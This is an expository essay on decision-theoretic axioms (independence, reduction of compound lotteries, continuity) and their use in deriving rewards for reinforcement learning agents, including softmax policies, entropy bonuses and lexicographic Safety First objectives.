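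So the dynamic argument is strong for anyone who thinks that branches that can no longer be reached should not affect a choice. For someone who denies this, the argument assumes much of what it is meant to prove, because independence is almost the same claim stated in terms of lotteries. It does show that an agent who rejects the axiom must take account of risks that are over, abandon some of its plans, or evaluate a gamble differently depending on how many stages it has. Pitis's notation already rules out the last option, because it multiplies the probabilities of the stages together.

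### Objectives that violate the axiom

Aversion to risk doesn't by itself conflict with independence. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its winnings prefers 9 for certain to an even chance of 0 or 25, because 3 is more than 2.5, even though the gamble pays 12.5 on average. Its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Conflict with independence arises when an agent ranks distributions of returns by something other than expected utility.

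A common example in finance and in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning is the mean of the worst 10 percent of returns. Compare a certain return of 10 with a gamble that returns 0 with probability 5 percent and 30 otherwise. For the certain return, the worst-10-percent mean is 10. For the gamble, half of the worst 10 percent consists of zeros and the other half of thirties, so the mean is 15 and the agent prefers the gamble. Now mix both with a certain 0:

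| Chance of the added 0 | 10 for certain | Gamble on 0 or 30 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 15 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

After an even mixture, zeros fill the entire worst 10 percent of both lotteries, so the strict preference becomes a tie. This violates Pitis's strict form. An agent facing an unavoidable 10 percent chance of complete failure also has no preference between getting 10 and getting 30 when it succeeds. Gustafsson's assumption that a loss on one branch always makes a lottery worse fails for the same reason.

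The preference reverses when there is a 5 percent chance of the added 0. The gamble then returns 0 with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75 percent, so outcomes of 30 make up only 0.25 percentage points of the worst 10 percent. This objective therefore violates even the weakest form of independence, and an agent that applied it afresh at each choice would be open to the money pump against reversals.

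The objective can also penalise randomising between equally good options. A guaranteed 12 has a worst-10-percent mean of 12, and so does a gamble that returns 0 with probability 6 percent and 30 otherwise. A fair coin toss between the two returns 0 with probability 3 percent and 12 with probability 50 percent, so its worst-10-percent mean is 0.07 × 12/0.1 = 8.4. The agent therefore prefers either option to the toss, whereas Machina's mother prefers the toss.

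Constraints are another source of violations. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises one expected reward while keeping the expected total of another above some limit. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that such objectives can violate independence. For example, let each lottery have an expected reward and an expected safety margin, and let the agent prefer any lottery with a margin of at least 0 to any lottery below that:

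| Lottery | Reward | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 0 |
| q | 6 | −1 |
| r | 0 | 1 |
| ½p + ½r | 1 | 0.5 |
| ½q + ½r | 3 | 0 |

The agent prefers p to q because q is not safe enough. When each is mixed evenly with r, both mixtures are safe enough and the one with q has the higher reward, so the preference reverses. The agent also prefers ½q + ½r to both q and r, which violates independence. Because a mixture can be better than either of its components, an agent with such a constraint may do best by choosing at random.

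A designer could avoid the violation by valuing safety at a fixed rate in units of reward. If each unit of margin is worth 5 units of reward, then p, q and r are worth 2, 1 and 5, and the mixtures are worth 3.5 and 3. The mixtures now preserve the ranking of p and q, but a large enough reward can make up for any shortfall in safety. A designer who wants a firm limit on the average has to decide whether that trade is acceptable.

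*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also discusses an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance. The agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. A policy without access to the first reward can't do this. The paper attributes the problem to its own additional axiom about time, and proposes adding information to the state to solve it.

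Recording the first reward in the state makes the best policy possible, but the objective also violates independence. Suppose the objective is the mean total minus three times its variance. A certain total of 2 is then better than a certain total of 1. Now mix each evenly with a certain total of 1. The mixture with 2 has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75, while the mixture with 1 is still a certain 1 and scores 1, which reverses the preference. With the first reward in the state, a designer can choose rewards that make the opposite pick optimal. But an expected sum of rewards always satisfies independence, even if each reward depends on the entire history, so no choice of rewards can reproduce the agent's ranking of all the lotteries.

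## Which randomness counts as a lottery

Machina's mother has more than one way to toss her coin. Someone else can toss it before the process begins and hand her a fixed plan, either "give the treat to Abigail" or "give it to Benjamin". She can press a button on a machine that picks a child by chance. Or she can pick a child at random herself. Chance enters Pitis's framework at the same three points:

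- a draw among prospects before the start, which is a prospect lottery in the sense of the axioms;
- the environment's transitions, which can be random even when the agent's actions are fixed;
- the agent's own randomised actions, when its policy is stochastic.

Each child has the same chance in every version. But the independence axiom applies to the machine and the mother's own random pick only if she must value them the same way she values the draw.

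### Reduction of compound lotteries

A compound lottery is a lottery whose prizes are lotteries. Reduction of compound lotteries is the principle that an agent is indifferent between a compound lottery and the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. For example, a 40 percent chance of a ticket that wins half the time is as good as a 20 percent chance of winning. For draws among prospects, the two are the same lottery in Pitis's notation, so the principle holds automatically.

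A randomised policy is different, because it is part of a single prospect. Let A and B be the mother's two fixed plans, followed from state s, and let Σ be the policy that picks each child with probability ½. Suppose that U(s, A) = U(s, B) = 10 and U(s, Σ) = 11. By the expected utility theorem, any assignment of numbers to prospects gives preferences that satisfy all four axioms, so this one does too. The mother values an even draw between the plans at 10 and her own random pick at 11. To exclude this, we need a further premise:

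U(s, Σ) = ½U(s, A) + ½U(s, B).

This again assumes reduction, here between a lottery over prospects and the chance inside a single prospect. The axiom on unrealisable actions doesn't supply this assumption, because it compares two policies followed from the same state, and a random draw between policies is not itself a policy. Pitis assumed reduction in two other steps. He treated prospects with stochastic policies as lotteries over prospects when he derived a reward in 2019, and in 2023 he represented every lottery over prospects by a distribution over starting states together with one policy.

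### When a draw and a policy produce the same process

Reduction would be hard to defend if the draw and the policy led to different courses of events. Game theorists call a draw among deterministic policies a mixed strategy, and a policy that randomises at each step a behavioural strategy. By Kuhn's theorem, every strategy of either kind has an equivalent of the other kind if the player has perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or which actions they took. *Different strokes in randomised strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) treats decision processes as the one-player case. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends the mixed-to-behavioural direction of the theorem to players who may be unaware of parts of the game.

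The cliff walk shows how the conversion works. Suppose a draw gives the walker one of three plans: drop to the middle path at the first step (probability 0.5), drop at the second step (0.3), or never drop (0.2). A single policy can produce the same process if, at each step, its chance of dropping equals the share of the remaining probability that belongs to plans that drop at that step. At the first step, the walker drops with probability 0.5. At the second, a walker who is still on the high path drops with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. After that, the walker never drops. The overall probabilities are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The policy needs memory to keep track of the step.

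The opposite conversion, from a policy to a draw among deterministic plans, can require infinitely many plans. A walker who drops from the high path with probability ½ at every step leaves it at the first step with probability ½, at the second with ¼, at the third with ⅛, and so on. Pitis's prospect lotteries contain only finitely many prospects, so no such lottery over deterministic plans matches this policy. His 2019 derivation still holds, because it needs only the conversion from finite draws to policies.

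Main and Randour show that the equivalence fails when memory is finite. A machine that sets its memory at random once and then acts deterministically cannot imitate the walker who tosses a coin at every step, even though that walker needs no memory. If the machine has 20 memory states and has stayed on the high path for 20 steps, it is repeating itself and will never drop.

Even where Kuhn's theorem holds, it guarantees only that the draw and the policy give the same probabilities to the same trajectories. For example, an even draw between "stay high forever" and "stay high for a thousand steps, then drop" is equivalent to a policy that stays high for a thousand steps and then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to drop. The walker could know the result of the draw from the beginning, but the policy has no result to know until the toss.

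### Early and late resolution

Some agents care about when uncertainty is resolved. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gave axioms for preferences over temporal lotteries, which specify when each uncertainty is resolved as well as how likely each result is. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) extended these preferences to strategies in decision problems with finitely many steps.

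Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent receives a prize worth 100 in a year. The coin can be tossed today or on the day of payment, and nothing the agent does in the meantime depends on the result. A Kreps–Porteus agent works backwards from the day of payment. If x is the expected value on that day, given what the agent knows after today, then the agent values waiting for the payment at W(x), where W is some increasing function.

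With an early toss, the agent will soon know that x is 100 or that x is 0, so today's value is ½W(100) + ½W(0). With a late toss, x stays at 50 and today's value is W(50). The ranking depends on the shape of W:

| W(x) | Toss today | Toss on the day of payment |
|---|---|---|
| x²/100 | 50 | 25 |
| x | 50 | 50 |
| 10√x | 50 | 70.7 |

The agent in the first row prefers to know early, and the agent in the last row prefers to wait. *Temporal Risk Resolution* reports experiments that measure these preferences with matching probabilities. For the agent in the first row, a 50 percent chance resolved today matches a 71 percent chance resolved on the day of payment, because 100 × 0.71² is about 50.

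Pope and Selten (2009) point out that the holder of a lottery ticket may prefer late resolution because she enjoys hoping for a million and wants the hope to last. *Anxiety and Decision Making with Delayed Resolution of Uncertainty* (1999) treats the feelings caused by an unresolved gamble as part of its utility. These feelings are separate from the practical usefulness of early news, which every expected utility maximiser values. For example, a student who learns in spring whether she has a scholarship can choose her housing accordingly.

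If we treat all chance alike, the early toss and the late toss are one lottery, and asymmetry rules out preferring it to itself. Pitis's prospects allow the preference at first, because the two tosses lead through different states and so belong to different prospects. The four axioms alone allow these prospects utilities of 50 and 25. Once reduction and dynamic consistency make the utility of an action a straight-line function of the average utility of what follows, only the middle row remains. The agent can still value hope if its state includes whether it knows the result, because the state "still waiting" can then have its own reward.

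Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, explain that standard models cannot in general combine consistent plans, indifference to when uncertainty resolves, and separate attitudes to risk and time. Kreps and Porteus proved that this indifference reduces their model to expected utility. The usual expected utility model of consumption uses a single curve for attitudes to both risk and time, so someone who strongly dislikes risky consumption must also strongly dislike consumption that varies from year to year.

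Caring about timing has odd results too. Kubler and his co-authors cite a calculation that, in one well-known model of asset prices, consumers would give up about 30 percent of their lifetime consumption to have all risk resolved early, even though they could not use the information. They also cite an experiment in which roughly 40 percent of subjects were indifferent to the timing. These findings cast doubt on particular versions of the Kreps–Porteus model, but a preference for early resolution can be much weaker than the 30 percent figure implies, and having such a preference involves no contradiction.

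### Base prospects

In 2026, Pitis stopped counting the agent's own randomness as a lottery. A base prospect is a starting state together with a deterministic policy, which may depend on the history, so all its randomness comes from the environment's transitions. A lottery over base prospects is a random draw, made outside the agent, that fixes a deterministic policy before the agent begins. The four axioms apply only to these lotteries, so they do not determine the value of a stochastic policy.

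The reason for the change was a conflict with the softmax policy (also called the Boltzmann policy), the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. Write Q(a) for the value of taking action a and then continuing. The softmax policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)). The number β, called the inverse temperature, is above zero, and the higher it is, the more the policy favours the best actions. Many algorithms also add a bonus for randomness, so that the value of a state is

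V = Σ π(a)Q(a) + H/β.

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) is the entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread.

Suppose two actions are each worth 10, β = 1, and the policy chooses each action with probability ½. The average value is 10 and the entropy is ln 2, so the value with the bonus is 10 + ln 2, or about 10.69. If the policy is an even lottery over the two actions, this violates independence, under which a mixture of two tied options ties with them. With base prospects there is no violation, because an outside draw between the two plans is worth 10, while the agent's own choice between them, which can be worth 10.69, is not a lottery in the new sense. The mother's case has the same pattern, except that the extra value there comes from fairness instead of from choosing.

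Dropping the bonus and keeping the softmax policy would restore the average, but an additional option could then make the agent worse off. An agent with a single action worth 10 has a value of 10. If it gains a second action worth 9, the policy with β = 1 takes the worse action 27 percent of the time, and the average falls to 9.73. With the entropy bonus, the value rises to 10.31 instead.

The restriction to deterministic policies leaves a gap in the derivation of rewards. Pitis writes that the 2019 proof applies unchanged, but that proof used stochastic policies to obtain its mixtures. Dynamic consistency between deterministic plans only requires that they be ranked in the same order before and after the action. Three plans worth 0, 50 and 100 after an action could be worth 0, 25 and 100 before it, and no reward and discount for the action would fit all three. Extending dynamic consistency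 to lotteries over plans closes the gap. This amounts to assuming that the agent doesn't care whether the outside draw comes before or after the action.

### The axioms that lead to softmax

For stochastic choice, Pitis adds two pairs of conditions, one about the probabilities of actions and the other about the value of having a menu of actions to choose from.

- Policy IIA (independence of irrelevant alternatives): the ratio of the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values.
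- Policy monotonicity: a better action has a higher probability.
- Value monotonicity: improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.
- Value IIA: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it, and the same rule holds for every menu.

The ε-greedy policy, a common alternative to softmax, violates Policy IIA. It takes the best action most of the time and otherwise picks uniformly at random. If it picks at random 10 percent of the time and the only actions are a and b, with a better than b, it takes a with probability 95 percent and b with probability 5 percent, a ratio of 19 to 1. Adding a third action better than both reduces the probabilities of a and b to 3.3 percent each, so the ratio becomes 1 to 1.

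Policy IIA and policy monotonicity lead to softmax probabilities when there are at least three actions. Suppose an advantage of one unit makes an action three times as likely. If a is one unit better than b, and b is one unit better than c, then a must be nine times as likely as c. Probability ratios therefore multiply when differences in value add, and the only increasing functions that behave this way are exponentials.

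The conditions on value then determine the bonus. Pitis requires a menu to have the same total value whatever order its actions are added in, and finds that removing an action chosen with probability p must lower the menu's value by −ln(1 − p)/β. With β = 1 and two actions worth 10, each has probability ½, and removing one lowers the value by 0.69. With three such actions, each has probability ⅓, and removing one lowers it by 0.41. So the menu of three is worth 10 + 0.69 + 0.41 = 11.10, which is 10 + ln 3. To apply the result throughout a decision process, Pitis also assumes that one averages the values of the next menus over the environment's transitions, just as one averages the utilities of deterministic plans.

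Pitis acknowledges that Value IIA is the strong assumption. Under plain averaging, removing one of two equal actions leaves the value unchanged, and so does removing one of three. The change in value is the same, but the removed action's probability is ½ in the first case and ⅓ in the second, so averaging violates Value IIA. Anyone who values an agent's random choice at the average of its results will therefore reject the axiom. An agent that always takes the best action avoids this objection when there are no ties, but it violates policy monotonicity because it gives two inferior actions of different value the same probability, zero.

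Pitis shows that, given the other assumptions, one could replace Value IIA and value monotonicity with the condition that a small improvement in an action raises the menu's value by the improvement times the action's probability. This condition sounds more natural, but accepting it involves the same commitment.

#### Near-duplicate actions

Policy IIA fails for actions that resemble each other. Pitis imagines a language model with 11 equally good responses, of which ten are paraphrases and one is different. Softmax gives each the same probability, so the paraphrases together receive about 91 percent and the different response 9 percent. The paraphrases also inflate the value. With β = 1, the bonus is ln 11, or 2.40, whereas two distinct responses would earn ln 2, or 0.69. An agent could therefore raise its value by rewording what it can already say.

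The nested logit model, a remedy from economics, groups similar actions and chooses a group before choosing an action within it. If choices between groups are less sensitive to value than choices within them, the paraphrases' share falls from 91 percent towards one half. The designer then has to decide which actions count as similar, and neither the four axioms nor the added ones settle that.

### Is it rational to value one's own ability to choose?

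Pitis defends the bonus as the value of having options. An agent that makes a choice itself can still adapt, which it can't do when an outside lottery decides. It should therefore weakly prefer making the choice to facing a lottery with the same probabilities. This supports a bonus of zero or more, but it doesn't show that the bonus should be positive when there is nothing to adapt to.

Expected utility already counts the value of anything an agent can learn. Suppose that action a is worth 2 or 5 and action b is worth 0 or 4, with even and independent chances. Without further information, the agent does best by taking a, which averages 3.5. If it learns both values before choosing, it averages 4. The plan "take whichever turns out better" is deterministic, so once the environment includes this information, the plan belongs to a base prospect and needs no bonus.

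Learning and Policy IIA can conflict, and the same numbers give an example. The better-informed agent takes *a* in three cases out of four and *b* in one. If it can also take an action *c* that is certainly worth 3, it takes *a* in two cases, *b* in one and *c* in one. The ratio of *a* to *b* falls from 3:1 to 2:1, although the agent learns nothing about either from *c*. Pitis uses these numbers against Thompson sampling, a method that draws a possible value for each action from the agent's beliefs and takes the action with the highest value.

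In one special case, learning and the softmax formula agree exactly. Suppose each action's value is 10 plus a random amount that the agent sees before it chooses. If these amounts are independent, average zero and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values) of the right width, the better of two actions is worth 10 + ln 2 on average. An onlooker who cannot see the amounts will see the agent choose with softmax probabilities. The agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser, and the entropy bonus represents information that the model omits. Pitis mentions this as a possible foundation, but says that one would still have to justify the noise and show that it keeps its form from step to step.

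If no such information exists, the bonus can lead an agent to give up reward for nothing. With β = 1, the agent values a choice between two actions worth 10 at 10.69, so it ranks giving up 0.5 for that choice (10.19) above receiving 10 outright. Yet every deterministic plan that begins by giving up the 0.5 is worth 9.5, and the agent ranks each of these plans, as a base prospect, below receiving 10 outright. The restricted axioms permit this because a menu is not a base prospect. Pitis also proves that the softmax policy's return, counted without the bonus, never falls as β rises. So in a fully known process with ordinary discounting, giving choice more weight never increases that return.

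The size of the premium is also arbitrary, because it depends on β, which the axioms don't determine. Behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the scale of the rewards. With β = 1, a thousand equivalent ways of getting 10 are together worth 16.91, more than a single action worth 16. With β = 10, they are worth only 10.69.

Someone might value choosing for its own sake and accept these drawbacks. This preference is coherent, but it departs from expected utility over the full set of policies. The entropy bonus is equivalent to a reward of −ln π(a)/β for taking action a, so the reward depends on how likely the agent was to act otherwise. That probability is not part of a realised history of states and actions, so no ordinary reward function can reproduce the bonus, even one with access to the whole history. Pitis calls the decision between the two kinds of value a matter of design. He takes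 the value of choice as a premise and concedes that his axioms do not explain it.

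## The continuity axiom and infinitely bad outcomes

The continuity axiom rules out prospects that are infinitely better or worse than others. Suppose someone would like a fresh loaf from a bakery across town (p), could make do with yesterday's bread at home (q), and might die in traffic on the way (r). Since p ≻ q ≻ r, the axiom requires two things:

- Some chance of death, above zero, is small enough that the trip is still better than staying at home.
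- Some chance of the fresh loaf, above zero, is small enough that a trip that otherwise ends in death is worse than staying at home.

Continuity requires that the best outcome with a small enough risk of the worst is still better than the middle outcome, and that the worst outcome with a small enough chance of the best is still worse than the middle one. If the best outcome is getting a loaf of bread and the worst is death, only the first requirement is controversial, since hardly anyone would accept near-certain death for a small chance of a loaf of bread.

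Let the fresh loaf have utility 10, yesterday's bread 9 and death −1,000,000. If the trip kills with probability ε, its expected utility is

10(1 − ε) − 1,000,000ε = 10 − 1,000,010ε.

This is more than 9 when ε is below 1 in 1,000,010. If death is worse, at −1 billion, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,000,000,010. The axiom allows any threshold above zero and rules out only refusing the trip at every risk, however small.

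### Death for a trifle

The classic objection to continuity is that nobody should risk their life for something as trivial as a fresher loaf, however small the risk. The usual reply is that people do this all the time, such as when they drive to a restaurant even though there is food at home, or cross a busy road to walk in the sun. Someone who refused to accept any added risk of death for a small pleasure could hardly leave the house.

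Behaviour alone doesn't establish a normative axiom. People may drive to dinner without thinking about the risk, and staying at home has risks too, such as falls and fires. The reply works only for a driver who knows that the trip is more dangerous than staying at home and still wants to go after thinking about it. But the risk can be as small as the driver likes, so someone who rejects a risk of 1 in a million can satisfy the axiom by accepting a risk of 1 in a trillion.

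The objection is harder to answer when one agent decides for many people. Suppose a company can deliver fresh loaves to two million people, and each delivery has a 1 in 2 million chance of killing someone. With the utilities above, every delivery is worth making, yet one person dies on average. A designer who thinks that no number of loaves is worth a life can't solve this by choosing a lower finite utility for death, because enough deliveries will still outweigh it. But this conclusion also depends on adding up benefits to different people, which the continuity axiom doesn't require.

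Pitis (2023) briefly defends the axiom as natural because probabilities are continuous. But this doesn't show that refusing every risk of death is a mistake. Someone who does so faces the same continuous probabilities as everyone else, but their preference jumps as soon as the risk rises above zero. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, finds strong arguments for independence, even in a version for infinitely many branches, but none as strong for continuity. He suggests that continuity may be only a technical convenience.

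Observed choices can't show that someone's preferences violate continuity. Someone who refuses the trip at a risk of 1 in a million, and again at 1 in a trillion, might still accept it at a smaller risk. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık 2018) accordingly describes continuity conditions of this kind as impossible to falsify empirically, even in principle.

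### Other forms of the axiom

Pitis's form requires one mixture of p and r that beats q and another that loses to it. Two other forms are common:

- *Exact indifference*: if p ≽ q ≽ r, some mixture of p and r ties with q.
- *Closed sets*: take all the values of α at which αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as q, and all the values at which q is at least as good as the mixture. Each set must contain its own boundary points. Israel Herstein and John Milnor introduced this form in 1953.

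In the bakery example, staying at home is at least as good as the trip at every risk of 1 in 1,000,010 or more. This set of risks includes its lowest point, where the two options tie. For someone who refuses every risk, the set contains every risk above zero but not zero itself, because that person would still prefer a completely safe trip. The set is missing its boundary point at zero, so it isn't closed, and the closed-set form of continuity fails.

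The three forms are equivalent if preferences satisfy asymmetry, negative transitivity and independence. To derive exact indifference from Pitis's form, we start with r for certain and gradually raise the chance of p. By independence, every increase makes the mixture better, so there is a single point where it goes from worse than q to better than q. The mixture can't be better than q at that point, because by continuity we could then add a little more r and it would still be better, so the change would have come earlier. By the same reasoning with p in place of r, it can't be worse than q there either, so we are indifferent between the two. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) states that Pitis's form and the closed-set form each give expected utility when combined with completeness, transitivity and independence.

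*Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* notes that, without independence, Pitis's form is weaker than the closed-set form. Suppose an agent likes every chance of winning a prize equally, except an even chance, which it likes less. It has only two levels of preference, so no three lotteries satisfy p ≻ q ≻ r, and Pitis's form holds trivially. The closed-set form fails, because chances of 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on are all as good as a certain win, but their limit, 0.5, is not.

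In *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, Dubra (2010) proves that if weak preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes are transitive, satisfy independence and include at least one strict preference, then the closed-set form of continuity and a version of Pitis's form together imply completeness. An agent whose preferences meet the other conditions but are incomplete must therefore violate at least one of the two forms.

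The household robot that serves Alice and Bob, and ranks outcomes by dominance, violates Pitis's form of the continuity axiom. It prefers (3, 1) to (2, 1), because Alice gains and Bob loses nothing, and it prefers both to (2, 0). But if we mix (3, 1) with any chance of (2, 0), however small, Bob's average falls below 1 and the robot no longer prefers the mixture to (2, 1). This happens because the robot has no rate at which it trades Bob's good for Alice's, even though none of the outcomes is infinitely bad.

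Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, splits Pitis's form into its two requirements and proves that, given the ordering axioms and independence, each implies the other. So someone who refuses every risk of death must also violate the requirement that a small enough chance of the best doesn't redeem the worst. The ranking in the discussion of independence that put the chance of a disaster first also violates this requirement, because if an outcome is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is infinitely valuable.

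### Utilities with several entries

In 1954, Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility without continuity. Agents still compare averages, but each lottery's average is a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single number. If the first entries of two vectors differ, the agent prefers the lottery with the higher one, whatever the other entries are. If they tie, the agent compares the second entries, and so on. Mathematicians call this lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way.

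For someone who refuses every risk of death, we can give the fresh loaf the vector (0, 10), yesterday's bread (0, 9) and death (−1, 0). A trip for the fresh loaf with a 1 in a billion chance of death has a first entry of −0.000000001 and a second entry just below 10. Yesterday's bread has a higher first entry, so this person prefers it regardless of the second entries.

Hausner's theorem assumes the form of independence that also preserves ties, which strict independence doesn't guarantee without continuity. His vectors are also less unique than ordinary utilities. We can still multiply each entry by a positive number and add constants, but we can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. If we add five times the first entry to the second, death becomes (−1, −5) and no ranking changes, because the second entry affects the ranking only when two lotteries have equal first entries.

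A single number can replace the vector if it comes from a number system larger than the reals. Let δ be positive but smaller than every positive real number. The three utilities can then be 10δ, 9δ and −1. In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) prove that if preferences over gambles are complete and meet a coherence condition, utilities in an extended number system can represent them.

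#### How many entries are enough

With n basic outcomes, n − 1 entries are always enough, because the probabilities sum to 1, so only n − 1 of them can vary freely. Prospects, however, can be infinite in number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) overstates Hausner's theorem by giving a finite number of entries for any set of outcomes. Nakamura says that Hausner's axioms yield infinitely many entries in general, and Russell also finds that some preferences require infinite sequences.

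A simple counterexample has only one kind of event, so histories differ only in length. Suppose an agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of length 0. If these chances are equal, it compares the chances of length 1, then of length 2, and so on. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence. But the difference between lengths 0 and 1 outweighs any multiple of the difference between 1 and 2, which outweighs any multiple of the difference between 2 and 3, and so on. Each level of importance needs its own entry, so no finite number of entries can represent the ranking.

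Nakamura gives an axiom that limits the number of entries to n. For two entries, the axiom roughly allows importance to drop infinitely only once. If x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ x₃ ≻ x₄, and the step from x₁ to x₂ matters infinitely more than the step from x₂ to x₃, then the step from x₂ to x₃ can't matter infinitely more than the step from x₃ to x₄.

### Putting safety first

Shakerinava and colleagues also describe a simple violation of continuity that needs only two entries. Let o† be an unsafe outcome. Their Safety First axiom requires that, for any safe lotteries p and q and any ε above zero,

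q ≻ εo† + (1−ε)p.

If p ≻ q ≻ o†, continuity requires some mixture of p and o† to be preferred to q. Under Safety First, q is preferred to every such mixture, so continuity fails. Continuity is still assumed among the safe outcomes. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* similarly assumes continuity within one set of options and uses a separate axiom for those outside it.

Under these assumptions, a safe outcome with ordinary utility v has the vector (0, v), and the unsafe outcome has (−1, 0). A lottery that is safe with probability α, and has average utility v when it is safe, has the vector (α − 1, αv), where the first entry is the negative of the probability of the unsafe outcome.

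To obtain rewards, they consider sequences of events and add an axiom called memorylessness. It allows an event to affect later preferences in only one way, by making everything after it irrelevant. Otherwise the ranking of what follows stays the same. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where r(e) is a vector of rewards and Γ(e) is a matrix that takes the place of the discount factor. The matrix is triangular, with zeros above the diagonal, so that lower-priority entries of u(τ) never affect higher-priority ones. Higher-priority entries can affect lower-priority ones. (The ranking by length satisfies memorylessness, so this general theorem also needs infinitely many entries in some cases. The two-entry results don't depend on that claim.)

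Under Safety First, the matrix for an event that doesn't end the process has the rows (1, 0) and (r, γ), where r is the event's ordinary reward and γ its ordinary discount. If what follows has the vector (u₁, u₂), the whole sequence has the vector

(u₁, (1 + u₁)r + γu₂).

Since 1 + u₁ is the probability of safety, the reward counts only in the cases that end safely. For example, suppose an event has a reward of 5 and a discount of 0.9, and what follows has probability 0.9 of being safe and is worth 10 if it is. What follows has the vector (−0.1, 9), so the event and what follows together have the vector (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 9) = (−0.1, 12.6). We get the same value directly, since a safe run is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 and has probability 0.9, and 0.9 × 14 = 12.6.

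### Optimal policies

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite decision process with lexicographic rewards has a deterministic optimal policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state. To prove this, they keep only the actions in each state that maximise the first entry. All remaining policies tie on that entry, so maximising the second is an ordinary single-reward problem, and the same step works for any further entries.

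Constrained problems don't always have such a policy. Suppose a shortcut carries a 10 percent risk, everything else is safe, and the designer limits the average risk to 5 percent. If half of all runs start at the shortcut, the agent can take it every time. If every run starts there, its best policy is to take it at random half the time. The best policy therefore depends on where runs start. The paper traces this to the independence axiom, which constrained problems violate. Lexicographic rewards satisfy independence and have simple optimal policies even though they violate continuity.

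This argument has a gap, because the theorem as stated requires every diagonal entry of the matrix to be below 1, and the Safety First matrix has a 1 in its top left corner. The 1 makes a disaster equally bad whenever it happens. If we discounted risk by 0.99 per step instead, a certain disaster after 500 steps would count as a risk of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, and the agent would prefer it to a 1 percent risk of disaster now.

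The conclusion seems to hold for Safety First anyway, as long as disasters end the process and the ordinary discounts are below 1. Suppose the agent takes only actions that keep its lowest attainable risk from rising on average. At any later time, the chance that a disaster has happened, plus the average lowest risk from then on, equals the original lowest risk. The chance of a disaster so far therefore never exceeds the original lowest risk, so the agent achieves the lowest possible risk. Among the policies that do this, it can maximise the second entry in the usual way.

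### When every action carries some risk

Under absolute priority for safety, ordinary rewards matter only when two options have exactly the same risk. In the paper's main illustration, several states carry the same 10 percent risk, so an agent can find two routes that are equally safe and take the more rewarding one. In practice, risks are rarely exactly equal. Consider three routes:

| Route | Risk of disaster | Time |
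|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 in a million | 10 minutes |
| Middle | 1 in a million | 12 minutes |
| Long | 0.9 in a million | 60 minutes |

Shakerinava and colleagues compare three ways to handle such a choice. A constraint sets a limit on risk and picks the quickest route within it. With a limit of 1 in a million, that is the middle route. A penalty converts risk into minutes at a fixed rate and adds them to the travel time. If a disaster counts as 5 million minutes, the totals for the routes are 25, 17 and 64.5 minutes, so the middle one is again the best. Lexicographic comparison picks the long route, which takes 48 minutes longer than the middle one but avoids a risk of 1 in 10 million.

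An agent with such priorities would base nearly everything it does on tiny differences in risk. If its risk estimates are accurate only to within 0.5 in a million, errors in them could determine whether it takes the middle or the long route. A constraint of zero risk is no better, because none of the three routes satisfies it.

One remedy is to treat small differences in risk as ties, but this can create cycles. Suppose an agent ignores differences in risk of up to 0.5 in a million, and options A, B and C have risks of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 in a million and rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The agent prefers B to A and C to B because of the reward, but A to C because of the risk. We can avoid the cycle by comparing each option's risk only with that of the safest option available. The agent then picks C when only B and C are available, but B when A is also available.

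A large finite penalty often works as well as absolute priority. Suppose any two policies either carry the same risk or differ in risk by at least 1 in 10,000, and their expected rewards differ by at most 100. A penalty above 1,000,000 then ranks the policies exactly as Safety First does. No finite penalty can do this if the differences in risk can be arbitrarily small. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, and that objectives that cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

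They suggest AI control as an application, such as keeping a system inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Absolute priority works best there if the designer's model assigns some actions a risk of exactly zero. But a zero usually means that the designer has decided to ignore a small risk. In that case, the designer made the trade-off while building the model, and the agent's preferences only appear to avoid it.

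### Unbounded utilities and long horizons

Continuity doesn't require utilities to be bounded, that is, to lie between two fixed numbers. Prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit satisfy it, because any two of them differ by a finite amount. Conversely, Safety First violates continuity even if both entries of every vector lie between −1 and 1.

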